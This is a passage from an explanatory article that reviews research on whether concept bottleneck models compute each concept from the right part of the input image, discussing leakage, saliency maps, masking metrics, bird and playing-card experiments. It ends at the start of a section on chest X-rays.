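# Do concept bottleneck models read each concept from the right part of the input, and can training make them?

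## What a concept bottleneck model is and when a concept is grounded

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that first predicts a set of concepts people have named in advance, such as "red wing" or "bone spur". It then predicts a label, such as a bird's species or the severity of a patient's arthritis, from those concept predictions alone. The design belongs to interpretable machine learning, which tries to build models whose decisions people can inspect. A radiologist who doubts the model's severity grade can see that "bone spur" got a high score and check the X-ray for one.

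That check only makes sense if the model computed the "bone spur" score from the part of the input that shows the bone. Since 2021, researchers have disagreed about how often CBMs compute concepts from the right part of the input and what it would take to make them do so.

### Two functions and three ways to train them

Researchers built models of this kind for faces and animals as early as 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea and gave it its current form. The model has the form f(g(x)). The concept predictor g maps an input x, such as the pixels of a photograph, to k numbers, one for each concept. The label predictor f maps those numbers to the label. The k numbers are the bottleneck, because f has no other access to x. It is easy to turn an existing image network into a concept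 bottleneck model by resizing one of its layers to k neurons and adding a loss that ties each neuron to one concept. In the paper's bird model, f was a single linear layer, so the score for each species was a weighted sum of concept scores.

Each training example has an input x, a list of concept labels c and a label y. The concept loss measures how far the predicted concepts are from c. For a yes/no concept it is usually the cross-entropy: if the model gives the concept probability p, the loss is −ln p when the concept label is "present" and −ln(1 − p) when it is "absent". The label loss measures the error of the final prediction in a similar way. Joint training minimises the two together, over all examples:

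total loss = label loss of f(g(x)) + λ × (sum of the concept losses of g(x))

The weight λ sets how much the concept loss counts. Koh and colleagues chose the value that gave the best label accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high, which was 0.01 for the birds and 1 for knee X-rays. As λ goes to zero, the model becomes an ordinary network trained without the concepts. As λ goes to infinity, training approaches the sequential method, which first fits g on the concept loss alone and then fits f on g's predictions. Independent training fits g the same way but fits f on the true concept labels, so f receives g's imperfect predictions only at test time.

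On the bird task, the jointly trained model misclassified 19.9% of test images, compared with 24.0% for independent training and 24.3% for sequential training. An ordinary network with the same layout misclassified 17.5%. The average concept error was about 3% under all three training methods, so the bottleneck seemed to provide accurate concept predictions with only a modest loss in classification accuracy.

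But the loss doesn't depend on where in the image g looks. Each concept label is a single yes or no for the whole image, so any g that outputs the right numbers gets the same loss, whichever pixels it used. Koh and colleagues took low concept error as a sign that the model's concepts line up with the real ones. However, they warn in a footnote that models which learn spurious correlations can still score well if the validation data have the same correlations, and one of their experiments swaps the backgrounds behind the birds.

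A user can also intervene on a CBM by replacing a predicted concept value with the correct one, and f then recomputes the label. On the knee X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3 of a grade, on a four-grade scale. Independently trained models had the lowest error once every concept was correct, as expected, because their f had learned from true values. One joint X-ray model with too small a λ did slightly worse when given the true concepts.

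A misplaced concept could also do practical harm during interventions. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) describes a "curved beak" score that tracks signs of the species elsewhere in the picture rather than the beak. If f has learned from such scores, it uses "curved beak" as evidence of species. A person who then inspects the beak and corrects the score gives f a number based on the beak's shape instead.

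### The birds and their labels

Much of the evidence in this dispute comes from one dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. For each photograph, one crowdworker who was not a birding expert marked which of 312 attributes were present and how certain each judgement was. The dataset also gives the positions of 15 body parts and records whether each is visible, so researchers often use it to test whether models read concepts from the right part of the image.

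The attribute labels are noisy. For example, one worker labeled a bird's belly red, while another chose "rufous" for the same species. Koh and colleagues replaced the individual labels with a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs have "black wing", every crow gets "black wing". They then dropped the attributes that held for fewer than 10 species after the vote, leaving 112. Most later work on CBMs uses this version of the labels.

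The vote turns instance-level labels, given separately for each image, into class-level labels, which all images of a species share. The knee X-rays kept their instance-level labels. Voting reduces the effect of individual workers' mistakes, but it also means that a crow with its wings hidden behind a branch is still labelled "black wing", and that a female can be labelled with the male's colours if most of the photographs show males. Saralajew and colleagues found that the class-level label differs from the worker's own judgement for about one in five image–concept pairs.

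Under class-level labels, c is a function of y, so knowing the species gives you all 112 concept labels. A network could therefore recognise the species from any cue, such as the silhouette, head or habitat, and then look up the concept labels in a table with 200 rows. Saralajew and colleagues point out that such a network can reach 100% concept accuracy without using the evidence for any individual concept.

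### What "grounded" means

The concept region is the part of the input that shows whether a concept is present, such as the wing for "red wing" or the bone and the break for "fracture". In bird images, the region moves with the bird, and for a few concepts it is the whole bird. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (Ramachandram, 2026) counts 19 of CUB's 312 attributes as whole-bird concepts, all describing size or shape.

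In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) formally define the local region of a concept in an image as a minimal set of input features that suffices to predict the concept fully. Taken literally, this definition can include places where the concept isn't visible. If the red-winged birds in a dataset are exactly the ones with black crowns, the crown pixels predict "red wing" perfectly and would qualify as its region. But the paper's own example makes clear that the region is meant to be where the concept can be seen, whatever else correlates with it. For "red fruit", it is the fruit in the foreground, with none of the background.

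A concept score is grounded if it depends on the content of its concept region and not on unrelated parts of the input. Changes outside the region should not change the score, and removing the concept from the region should lower it. A network that outputs 0.5 for every image meets only the first condition. A network that scores "red wing" by adding up all the red in the image responds to the wing but fails the first condition, because a red flower in the background would also raise the score. Real networks will seldom meet either condition exactly, so in practice groundedness is a matter of degree.

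Papers use different terms for what is, for most purposes, the same property. Raman and colleagues say that a model "respects localities". *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2024) asks for input features that share the meaning of the concept. *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) calls a concept trustworthy if the model derives it from the relevant region.

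### Accuracy and leakage are different things

A concept is accurate if its score agrees with the concept label. Accuracy concerns only the model's outputs and, as the species lookup table shows, can imply little about which parts of the input the score depends on.

Leakage is harder to distinguish from groundedness. It means that a concept score carries information about the label beyond what the concept itself provides. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines two kinds of leakage using mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let C be the true value of a concept, Ĉ the model's representation of it, and Y the label. Task leakage occurs when I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), meaning that the model's representation carries more information about the label than the true concept does. Inter-concept leakage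 occurs when Ĉ carries more information about some other concept than C does.

The clearest demonstration is in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021). The task was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The data contained no 4s or 5s, so both concepts were false for every image, and a classifier that used their true values could only guess, with 50% accuracy. The training was sequential, so g never received any odd/even labels, but f still reached 69% accuracy from the two predicted probabilities. The predicted probability of "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary of "4", so a digit that looks a bit more like a 4 gets a slightly higher score. These small differences carry substantial information about the digit's shape.

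A score can be grounded and still leak. For example, a "red wing" score might depend only on wing pixels but be 0.80 for scarlet wings and 0.95 for crimson ones, even though both are red. If the shade differs between species, the score leaks because it carries information about the species beyond whether the wing is red.

A model can also have no leakage and still have ungrounded concepts. Suppose the species lookup table outputs only zeros and ones. On class-level labels, every output equals the true label, so Ĉ = C, the two quantities in the definition are equal, and there is no leakage. The model would therefore get a perfect score on a leakage measure, even though its "red wing" output need not come from a wing.

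Grounding also doesn't guarantee accuracy, at least as people usually measure it on CUB. If a black-tailed bird's tail is out of the frame, a grounded "black tail" score should be low, but the class-level label still marks the concept as present, so the low score counts as an error.

Raman and colleagues list the confusion of locality with leakage among the common misconceptions about their work. (It can't have helped that they named one of their own metrics "locality leakage". It measures how far an adversary can push a concept score by altering only pixels outside the region.)

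### Two concepts that always occur together

We can't tell from the training loss whether a concept is grounded. Suppose, for example, that the bird has a red wing and a black crown in 50 of 100 training photographs, and neither in the other 50. Let w = +1 for a red wing and −1 otherwise, and h = +1 for a black crown and −1 otherwise. Then w = h in every training photograph.

Let the score for "red wing" be p = σ(a·w + b·h), where the logistic function σ turns any number into a probability and training sets the weights a and b. A grounded predictor has b = 0.

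With a = 2.2 and b = 0, red-winged birds get p = σ(2.2) ≈ 0.90 and the others get 0.10, so the loss is −ln 0.90 ≈ 0.105 on each photograph and 10.5 in total. With a = 0 and b = 2.2, the score doesn't depend on the wing. But w = h in every photograph, so each one gets the same score and the total is again 10.5. The label loss doesn't distinguish the two predictors either. In joint or sequential training, f receives the same numbers from both, so for any given f and λ, both predictors give the same label loss. In independent training, f is trained without the predictors' outputs.

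The loss depends only on the sum a + b, so if gradient descent starts from a = b = 0, the two weights receive the same gradient at every step and stay equal. Training ends at roughly a = b = 1.1, and the model draws half of its evidence from the wrong part of the input.

Then comes a test bird with a red wing and a brown crown, so w = +1 and h = −1.

| | Uses the wing | Uses both | Uses the crown |
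|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (a, b) | (2.2, 0) | (1.1, 1.1) | (0, 2.2) |
| Loss per training photograph | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| "Red wing" score for the test bird | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Loss on the test bird | 0.105 | 0.69 | 2.3 |
| Score for a red-winged training bird with its wing hidden (w = 0) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Only an image that breaks the pairing can distinguish the three, because all of them would reach 100% concept accuracy on a held-out set with the same pairing as the training set.

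Furby and colleagues produced a real case using pictures of playing cards, where each concept is a card and the label is a three-card poker hand. In one version of the data, the Two and Four of Hearts appeared only in one hand, together with the Three. The models reached 99.99% concept accuracy, but for most concepts they relied on the wrong cards. One of the few exceptions was the Four of Clubs, which appeared in two hands, with different other cards each time.

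The pairing doesn't have to be perfect, either. Raman and colleagues state a theorem for imperfect cues. Suppose a model predicts some concepts perfectly, and s of them are cues for a further concept. Each cue occurs in at least a fraction β of images and, when it occurs, is correct with probability at least 1 − α. Then there is a predictor for the further concept that uses only the cues and has an error rate of at most α + (1 − β)^s. With five cues that each occur in half of the images and are right 95% of the time, the bound is 0.05 + 0.03, or about 8% error, for a predictor that never uses the concept's own region. The second term requires the cues to occur independently of one another, which they won't in bird images, where attributes occur together by species. The theorem also establishes only that such a predictor exists, so experiments are needed to test whether training finds it.

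### Looking for the evidence

Researchers mostly use two kinds of test to find out what a concept score depends on. The first uses a saliency map, an image that shows the estimated contribution of each input pixel to an output. Many methods work backwards through the network from the concept score to estimate how strongly the score would respond to a change in each pixel. In the example above, the map for "red wing" should highlight the wing for the first predictor and the crown for the last.

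A masking test hides or blurs part of the input and measures how much the concept score changes. A grounded score should drop more when the concept's own region is hidden than when an unrelated region is. The bottom row of the table gives a small example, in which hiding the wing lowers the first predictor's score from 0.90 to 0.50 but does not change the last predictor's score.

Huang and colleagues apply both tools to a single photograph of a bird. An ordinary CBM gave "grey forehead" a probability of 86.4%. The saliency map for that concept concentrated on the bird's underside, and when they removed the head from the picture, the probability only fell to 82.7%. One example is weak evidence about the average concept, and researchers disagree about how far to trust either tool.

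Researchers disagree about what to conclude from such results. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) represents the view that naming an output does not determine what evidence the model uses for it. Its saliency maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird. Furby and colleagues think better labels are enough, because an unmodified CBM can learn to use the right features if every concept marked "present" is visible and concepts occur in varied combinations. Others think training must specify each concept's location. Ramachandram's model supports them, since its attention settled on the correct body parts only after a loss pulled it towards annotated positions. Still others want the architecture to restrict which features each concept can use. Ramachandram's model does this too, with fixed connections that give a wing concept only the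 wing's features. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some outside information in the concept scores is acceptable, and often necessary, when the named concepts are too few to determine the label, as is usual except in benchmarks.

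## The case that concept names do not fix the evidence

The strongest form of the view that a concept's name doesn't fix the evidence behind it is that an accurate, well-named concept score gives a user no reason to think the score came from the concept region, and that researchers who checked on photographs have mostly found that it didn't. This is a weaker claim than saying that networks always use the wrong pixels. The first evidence, in 2021, was a handful of saliency maps. Later studies added distances, masks and adversarial attacks, and some of this evidence is much stronger than the rest.

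### Saliency maps for wings and legs

Margeloiu and colleagues trained CBMs on the same bird photographs and knee X-rays as Koh and colleagues, then examined which pixels the bird concepts depended on. They used three saliency methods. The plain gradient measures how much a concept's score responds to a tiny change in each pixel, and the other two methods build on it. SmoothGrad averages these gradients over many noisy copies of the photograph. Integrated Gradients starts from an image of random noise, turns it step by step into the photograph, and adds up what each pixel contributes to the score at each step.

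CUB splits a feature such as wing pattern into several yes/no concepts, so "solid", "spotted" and "striped" wings each had a map, and another map averaged the three. All of these maps covered the whole bird. For leg colour, none of the three methods highlighted the leg, and the maps for bill shape had a similar problem. Both models had predicted the concepts in these photographs correctly, so wrong predictions don't explain the misplaced maps.

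One of the two models was trained jointly and the other independently, and the maps were equally bad for both. In independent training the label loss never reaches g, so it can't be the only cause of the bad maps.

This is weak evidence about CBMs in general. Margeloiu and colleagues show selected pictures and don't measure how often the maps miss the relevant part of the input. They also suspect that existing saliency methods may be ill-suited to concept bottlenecks, in which case the method could be causing the smeared maps.

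### The knee X-rays show a different fault

Another experiment by Margeloiu and colleagues is not further evidence for the same conclusion, although it looks like it. They trained CBMs with only one concept in the bottleneck, using each of the ten X-ray concepts in turn, and measured the error in the predicted severity grade. For comparison, they also predicted the grade from the concept's true value.

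| Source of the concept values | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The errors are root mean squares, measured in grades. The true value of a single concept predicts overall severity poorly. But one jointly trained concept score predicted severity almost as well as all ten together, so it must have carried far more information than the concept it was named for.

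That is leakage, which does not show where on the X-ray the information came from. The independently trained models had almost no leakage in this test, yet their saliency maps on the bird images were as misplaced as the joint model's.

Margeloiu and colleagues found a related problem on the birds. They measured how much each species prediction depended on each concept, and compared this with the same measure in a model given the true concepts. The agreement (R², where 1 is perfect) was 0.47 for sequential training and 0.24 for joint training. This too concerns how f uses the scores, not how g computes them.

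Recent work makes the same distinction. Saralajew and colleagues distinguish label predictors that use information beyond the named concepts from concept scores that are predictive but not visually grounded. In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) trace leakage to joint training with a small λ, but point out that training on concept labels alone doesn't stop a score from relying on something that always accompanies the concept, such as a blue background.

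Their own test trains several CBMs separately and combines the concept predictor g of one with the label predictor f of another. If g has developed an encoding that only its own f can use, the combination should fail. On simple coloured shapes, as they lowered λ, the accuracy of the swapped pairs fell to chance while the original pairs stayed nearly perfect. On CUB with λ = 1, swapping lowered the joint model's accuracy by only 0.49 percentage points on average, so a CBM with strong concept supervision can have little leakage of this kind on that dataset. But the test can't detect a lack of grounding, because two concept predictors that both recognise the species and look up its attributes would be interchangeable.

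### From pictures to distances

Two years after the first saliency maps, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, who later ran the playing-card experiments, repeated the bird test in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023). They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the concept score backwards through the network, from each neuron to the neurons that fed it, keeping the total constant until it reaches the pixels. The resulting maps tend to highlight connected regions, while Integrated Gradients gives scattered pixels, so the method is a reasonable choice for body parts.

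Furby and colleagues trained four models, one independent, one sequential and two joint, with concept accuracies between 94.9% and 96.9%. In all four, relevance generally spread over the whole bird. Strong relevance appeared most often on the eye, even for concepts that had nothing to do with eyes. On one photograph of a Bewick's wren, the relevance maps for "brown crown" and "pointed wings" looked alike, and the concepts scored 0.997 and 0.998. The researchers take this as a sign that the model predicts different concepts from the same features. A network that identified the species and then inferred the concepts from it would produce the same pattern.

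Furby and colleagues also measured the distance from the most salient pixel to the correct body part, which CUB marks with a single point. In images 299 pixels wide, the distance averaged around 100 pixels with relevance propagation and about a third more with Integrated Gradients. A pixel picked at random from such an image is on average 114 pixels from the centre, so the most salient pixel was not much closer to the correct body part than a random pixel is to the middle of the image.

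One of their observations hardly depends on saliency methods. In a photograph of a Le Conte's sparrow, the models correctly predicted "bill shorter than head" although the bill wasn't visible. If the concept region isn't in the picture, a confident score must be based on something else. Class-level labels require such predictions, and a birdwatcher who recognised the species would give the same answer.

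In the same study, one joint model's map for "dagger-shaped bill" fell on the bill in a photograph of an elegant tern, but the model used the same features for other concepts in that photograph. Someone who saw only the bill map would have wrongly concluded that the model was grounded.

Furby and colleagues thought the likely cause was that neither the data nor the training method forces the model to use a separate region for each concept. They also blamed the class-level labels and suggested that instance-level labels might help.

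### Three ways to measure locality

Saliency maps estimate which pixels matter without changing any of them much. The workshop paper *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Obey Locality?* (Raman, 2023) instead changed features outside the concept's region and checked whether the concept score changed. Raman and colleagues developed the idea in a 2024 preprint, published in a journal in 2025, which uses three metrics. Here g_j(x) is the score of concept j on image x, and L_j(x) is that concept's region.

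**Locality leakage** allows an adversary to change anything outside the region:

locality leakage = average over j of the largest |g_j(x′) − g_j(x)|, for any x′ identical to x inside L_j(x)

A value of 0 means no change outside the region can move the score, and a value of 1 means such changes can move it from one extreme to the other. In practice, Raman and colleagues search for x′ with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the permitted pixels in the direction that changes the score most.

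**Locality intervention** only uses real images from the dataset:

locality intervention = average over j of the largest |g_j(x′) − g_j(x)|, for any x′ in the dataset with the same true value of concept j

The metric tests whether a score is consistent, on the idea that the "red wing" score should be the same for all red-winged birds, whatever else differs between them. But the formula doesn't keep the concept region fixed. Another bird's wing may have a different shade, shape or position, so a grounded score could change for good reasons. The metric also can't detect the species lookup table, which gets a perfect 0 on class-level labels because it gives every red-winged bird the same "red wing" output.

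**Locality masking** hides one region at a time under a constant colour. If m_j(x) is the image with the region of concept j hidden, then:

relevant masking = average over j of |g_j(m_j(x)) − g_j(x)|

irrelevant masking = average over j, and over every concept i whose region doesn't overlap with that of j, of |g_j(m_i(x)) − g_j(x)|

Of the three metrics, this one comes closest to the definition of a grounded score. Masking the relevant part of the input should change the score a lot, while masking irrelevant parts should barely change it.

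### Hiding the tail

Raman and colleagues applied the masking test to CUB and to COCO (Common Objects in Context), a collection of photographs of everyday scenes with a box drawn around each object. For COCO, they chose ten kinds of object, such as "bowl", as concepts and labeled each scene by whether it contained any object from a fixed subset. For CUB, they blacked out pixels up to 0.3 of the image width from a part's marked position, but only those closer to that part than to any other.

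On CUB, hiding the concept's own region changed its score by 0.113 on average, and hiding an unrelated region changed it by 0.107. Hiding the belly, for example, changed the model's "belly" scores about as much as its "back" scores. Filling the masks with the average colour instead of black gave similar results. On COCO the changes were 0.144 and 0.095, so the concept's own region mattered more, but hiding an unrelated region still had about two thirds of the effect.

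The size of these numbers is hard to judge, because even a grounded model wouldn't get near 1 on CUB. Most concepts are absent from any given bird, and a score that is already near 0 can't fall much. For one Baltimore oriole, the independent model in the 2023 study by Furby and colleagues predicted 24 of the 112 concepts as present. If hiding a part always reduced the scores of its concepts to 0, the average change for that bird would be 24/112, or about 0.21. The two CUB figures are almost equal, which is more informative than their size.

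Raman and colleagues also covered the tail with larger and larger masks, testing concepts the model had predicted with at least 75% confidence. Even a large mask left the scores for tail colour and tail shape mostly unchanged. The researchers suggest that the model infers the tail from the chest, and that it may have to, because some CUB photographs don't show the tail.

They then repeated the test on three newer kinds of CBM. A label-free CBM has a language model propose the concepts and needs no human concept labels. A concept embedding model represents each concept as a vector instead of a single number, which gives it more capacity. A probabilistic CBM also uses vectors, but models the uncertainty in each one with a normal distribution.

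| | CUB, relevant | CUB, irrelevant | COCO, relevant | COCO, irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 | not tested | not tested |
| Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

None of the models separates the right region from the wrong one on CUB. Raman and colleagues see some promise in the probabilistic CBM because, on COCO, hiding the relevant region changes its concept scores three times as much as hiding an irrelevant one. But hiding a bowl changed its "bowl" score by only 0.024. Either the model mostly infers the bowl from the rest of the scene, or its scores vary over a narrow range, and neither would make it well grounded.

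### More combinations of concepts

If models go wrong because concepts occur together, training on more varied combinations should help. Raman and colleagues tested this by keeping between 25% and 100% of the distinct concept combinations in the training data and discarding images with the other combinations. Locality intervention fell as the number of combinations grew. With half of the combinations, it was 0.06 on a synthetic dataset of simple shapes and 0.14 on CUB and COCO.

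They conclude that practitioners should use large datasets with diverse combinations of concepts. This is sensible advice, but the experiment supports it less firmly than it seems. Discarding combinations also discards images, so the models with fewer combinations had less training data. On CUB, where each species has a single set of concept labels, discarding combinations removes whole species. The improvement also doesn't show that any concept score came to depend on the right region, because locality intervention measures consistency.

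### What the theorem needs

Raman and colleagues support the experiments with their theorem about imperfect cues, which bounds the error at α + (1 − β)^s. For ten cues (s = 10) that each occur in 30% of images (β = 0.3) and are right about "red wing" 95% of the time (α = 0.05), the bound is 0.05 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 7.8%.

The proof constructs the predictor, which checks the ten cues in a fixed order and outputs the value indicated by the first one that occurs in the image. If none occurs, it outputs "absent". It can be wrong because the cue it used was misleading, which accounts for the 0.05, or because there was no cue, which accounts for the 0.028.

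The 0.7¹⁰ depends on the cues occurring independently, which the theorem doesn't list as a condition. The 0.05 depends on another unstated assumption, that a cue is still right 95% of the time when all the earlier cues are missing. That could easily be false, since the absence of the earlier cues may itself be evidence about the wing.

The bound fails for ten concepts that always occur together. Suppose all ten are present in the same 30% of images and absent from the other 70%. Each concept still satisfies the theorem's conditions. If half the birds in that 70% have red wings, the predictor is wrong in 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 36.5% of images. No other predictor using only these cues could do better.

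A weaker version of the theorem does not assume independence. If each cue occurs in exactly 30% of images, it can cause errors in at most 0.3 × 0.05 = 1.5% of all images, so ten cues can cause errors in at most 15%. The total error is at most 15% plus the share of images with no cue. This bound is much looser, but it still allows accurate predictors that ignore the concept region. On CUB with class-level labels, the theorem is unnecessary because the species alone determines every concept label.

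### Shapes that give no clues about each other

The paper's boldest claim is that CBMs use input from outside a concept's region even when there is no correlation to exploit. Raman and colleagues tested this on generated images with one, two, four or eight fixed positions, each holding either a square or a triangle. The concepts are "is square" and "is triangle" for each position. The shape in one position gives no information about the shape in another, so a concept score that relied on the wrong position would lose accuracy. With the red wing and the black crown, by contrast, the training loss couldn't distinguish a score that relied on one from a score that relied on the other.

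Raman and colleagues trained convolutional networks with three to seven layers until all of them reached perfect concept accuracy, but locality leakage was still at least 0.4 in every case and above 0.9 for the seven-layer networks. Deeper networks usually also have more parameters and a larger receptive field, so they repeated the comparison with each of these held constant. Locality leakage in the seven-layer networks was still 1.0. They therefore attribute the leakage to depth itself, at least for convolutional networks. In small fully connected networks, however, extra layers often went with less locality leakage, although the results varied a lot between runs.

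Changes to training didn't solve the problem either:

- **Stopping early.** After 30 or more passes through the data, accuracy was perfect and locality leakage was at least 0.9. No stopping point gave perfect accuracy and low locality leakage.
- **Weight decay**, which penalises large weights. Strong penalties brought locality leakage down to 0.5 but also reduced accuracy.
- **Adversarial training**, which trains the network on adversarially altered inputs. Locality leakage stayed between 0.6 and 0.9, and was at least 0.8 for six and seven layers.

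They also added a direct connection from the input to the label, which earlier researchers had used to reduce ordinary leakage, but networks with five and seven layers still had locality leakage near 1. Two existing measures of whether concept scores carry information about other concepts barely changed with depth, while locality leakage rose steeply. This supports their argument that grounding and leakage are separate problems, if locality leakage does measure grounding.

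### What an adversary's success shows

There is good reason to doubt that high locality leakage means a model reads concepts from the wrong part of the input. The seven-layer network had the worst possible leakage, 1.000, but did well on ordinary masking. Hiding a shape changed that shape's scores by 0.500 on average, while hiding a different shape changed them by only 0.052.

A perfectly grounded predictor should get 0.500 if squares and triangles are equally common. Before masking, its "is square" score is 1 for half of the images and 0 for the other half. Once the shape is hidden, it outputs the same value q for every image, so the average change is ½(1 − q) + ½q = ½, whatever q is. An ideal predictor's irrelevant figure would be 0, and this network's is only slightly higher, at 0.052. On ordinary images, the network evidently relied on the right shape.

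(A note of caution: the caption above these figures says that the paper does not evaluate masking on the synthetic shapes, even though the table gives values for it. Raman and colleagues don't discuss the figures in their text. The exact match with ½ suggests that they are genuine masking results, but the objection would be firmer if someone repeated the test.)

So an adversary can change a score using pixels that the model doesn't normally rely on. Ordinary image classifiers have the same weakness. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) replaced a small square near the corner of a photograph, about 2% of the image, with noise computed to fool a standard classifier. The square avoided the main object, and its values could go beyond those of any real pixel. In 98% of attempts, the classifier no longer gave its original answer, but moving the noise by a single pixel brought that answer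 back with high confidence. The classifier probably hadn't been recognising the object by the corner of the photograph. Karmon and colleagues also made patches that worked on many images and in many positions, but these patterns wouldn't turn up in a normal photograph either.

Rothberg, Chen and colleagues (2019) interpret such attacks differently in *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification*. When they altered only the background pixels of images, accuracy fell from 99.19% to 0.08% on handwritten digits and from 95.17% to 59.26% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They concluded that classifiers depend too much on backgrounds. The digits are a poor example of this because their background is plain black and the altered images look unlike anything in the training data.

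Rothberg and colleagues have a better argument, that training on images with adversarial backgrounds also reduced the loss on unaltered images, by 4.35% for the digits and 1.63% for the photographs. It's not obvious why this would happen if the networks didn't normally use the background. But the gains are small and come from one network per condition, and adversarial images might help for other reasons, such as by discouraging overfitting.

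Raman and colleagues anticipated part of the objection by testing a version of locality leakage that penalises large changes to the image. They still found slightly altered images with leakage values near 1. This answers the complaint that the adversary has to produce absurd pictures, but it doesn't establish that the model uses those pixels when nobody is attacking it. Locality leakage matters if someone might tamper with the input, for example by editing the margins of an X-ray to raise the "bone spur" score. For a radiologist with an untampered X-ray, masking is more informative.

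The choice of metric changes which models look best. On the synthetic shapes, the concept embedding model and the probabilistic CBM had lower locality leakage than the standard CBM, and Raman and colleagues recommend such models partly for that reason. Masking reverses the order:

| Synthetic shapes | Locality leakage | Relevant masking | Irrelevant masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM, seven layers | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.052 |
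| Concept embedding model | 0.724 | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.635 | 0.384 | 0.329 |

In both recommended models, hiding an unrelated shape affected a concept score almost as much as hiding the right shape. The standard CBM was clearly the best of the three at making each concept score depend on its own region.

The objection doesn't affect the bird results, which come from ordinary masking and from predictions about parts that weren't in the picture. But it does weaken the claim that CBMs fail to use concept regions even when concepts are uncorrelated. A standard CBM trained only on named yes/no labels mostly used the right regions when the shapes varied independently, but mostly didn't when each species had a fixed set of attributes.

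## The case that better labels are enough

Furby and colleagues (2024) would expect this difference between shapes that vary independently and birds whose species fixes their attributes, because they blame the training data. They say an unmodified CBM needs labelled concepts that are visible and occur in varied combinations. CUB with class-level labels meets neither condition. Earlier saliency studies had looked only at CUB, so they couldn't show whether the fault lay in CBMs or in that dataset.

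### Three playing cards

To control both conditions, Furby and colleagues generated their playing-card images, which show three cards in a row on a random background and vary in the cards' size, rotation and position. The label is the rank of the hand, such as a pair or a flush, and every card marked "present" is in the picture. The dataset has three versions with 10,000 images each, 70% of them for training:

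- **Random cards** shows any three of the 52 cards. The hands are very unequal in number, with 5,191 training images of the lowest rank ("high card") and only 20 of a straight flush.
- **Poker cards** balances the ranks, so some combinations recur often. Only 48 different straight flushes exist, and they fill 1,166 training images.
- **Class-level poker cards** uses 11 cards and one fixed hand for each rank. The hand determines every concept label, just as the species does on CUB.

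The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, as in their 2023 bird study, and measured what share of the positive relevance on the three cards fell on the right one. A map spread evenly over the cards would score one third. For most concepts in the random and poker versions, the share was between 70% and 80%. A network with the same layout but no concept loss scored about chance (30–40%), as expected, because nothing in its training tied its outputs to particular cards.

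The measure ignores relevance on the background, and 20–30% of the relevance on the cards still fell on the wrong ones. The other saliency methods mostly gave similar results, although one highlighted the wrong card for the King of Hearts.

For random cards, a stronger argument uses accuracy instead of saliency maps. Each card is absent from 49 of every 52 images, so a model that always answered "absent" would be 94.2% accurate. The CBMs reached 99.93%. Even if all their errors were missed cards, they would have found almost 99% of the cards that were there. Knowing the other two cards in an image barely helps to predict the third, so the models must have been reading the card itself.

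This is good evidence that the usual concept loss can produce grounded concepts. The poker version also shows that the combinations don't have to be completely random.

### Cards that give the hand away

The class-level version, in which most concepts were not grounded, has only six hands:

| Hand | Cards | Cards found in no other hand |
|---|---|---|
| Straight flush | 2♥ 3♥ 4♥ | 2♥, 4♥ |
| Three of a kind | 4♣ 4♦ 4♠ | none |
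| Straight | 3♥ 4♣ 5♦ | none |
| Flush | 4♦ 6♦ 9♦ | 6♦, 9♦ |
| Pair | 5♣ 5♦ 10♥ | 5♣ |
| High card | 4♠ 5♦ 10♥ | none |

According to the list of hands, the Two and Four of Hearts always appear together, so their labels are identical, like those of the red wing and the black crown. Furby and colleagues explain that the model therefore has no way to separate the two cards' pixels. They say the same of the Three, but it also appears in the straight.

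No other card has the same labels as the Three of Hearts, which appears with four different partners, as many as the Four of Clubs. The Five of Diamonds has five, more than any other card. But the researchers found only the Four of Clubs and the Four of Spades to be grounded, so varied partners can't be the whole explanation.

The last column of the table suggests a better one. The Four of Clubs and the Four of Spades are the only two cards that never appear in a hand with a give-away card, one that identifies the hand by itself. In a pair, for example, a network that detects the Five of Clubs can infer the other two cards without using the parts of the image that show them. The saliency maps fit this account, since the scores for the Five of Diamonds and the Ten of Hearts both drew on the Five of Clubs. With only eleven cards, the pattern could be a coincidence. But if it holds more generally,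 models trained on photographs of birds will probably have the same problem, because many species have a distinctive mark that identifies them.

The Five of Clubs also shows a weakness in the measure. Its own share of relevance was high only because the network used the same card for other concepts too, but a high share would normally count as grounding.

### Chest X-rays

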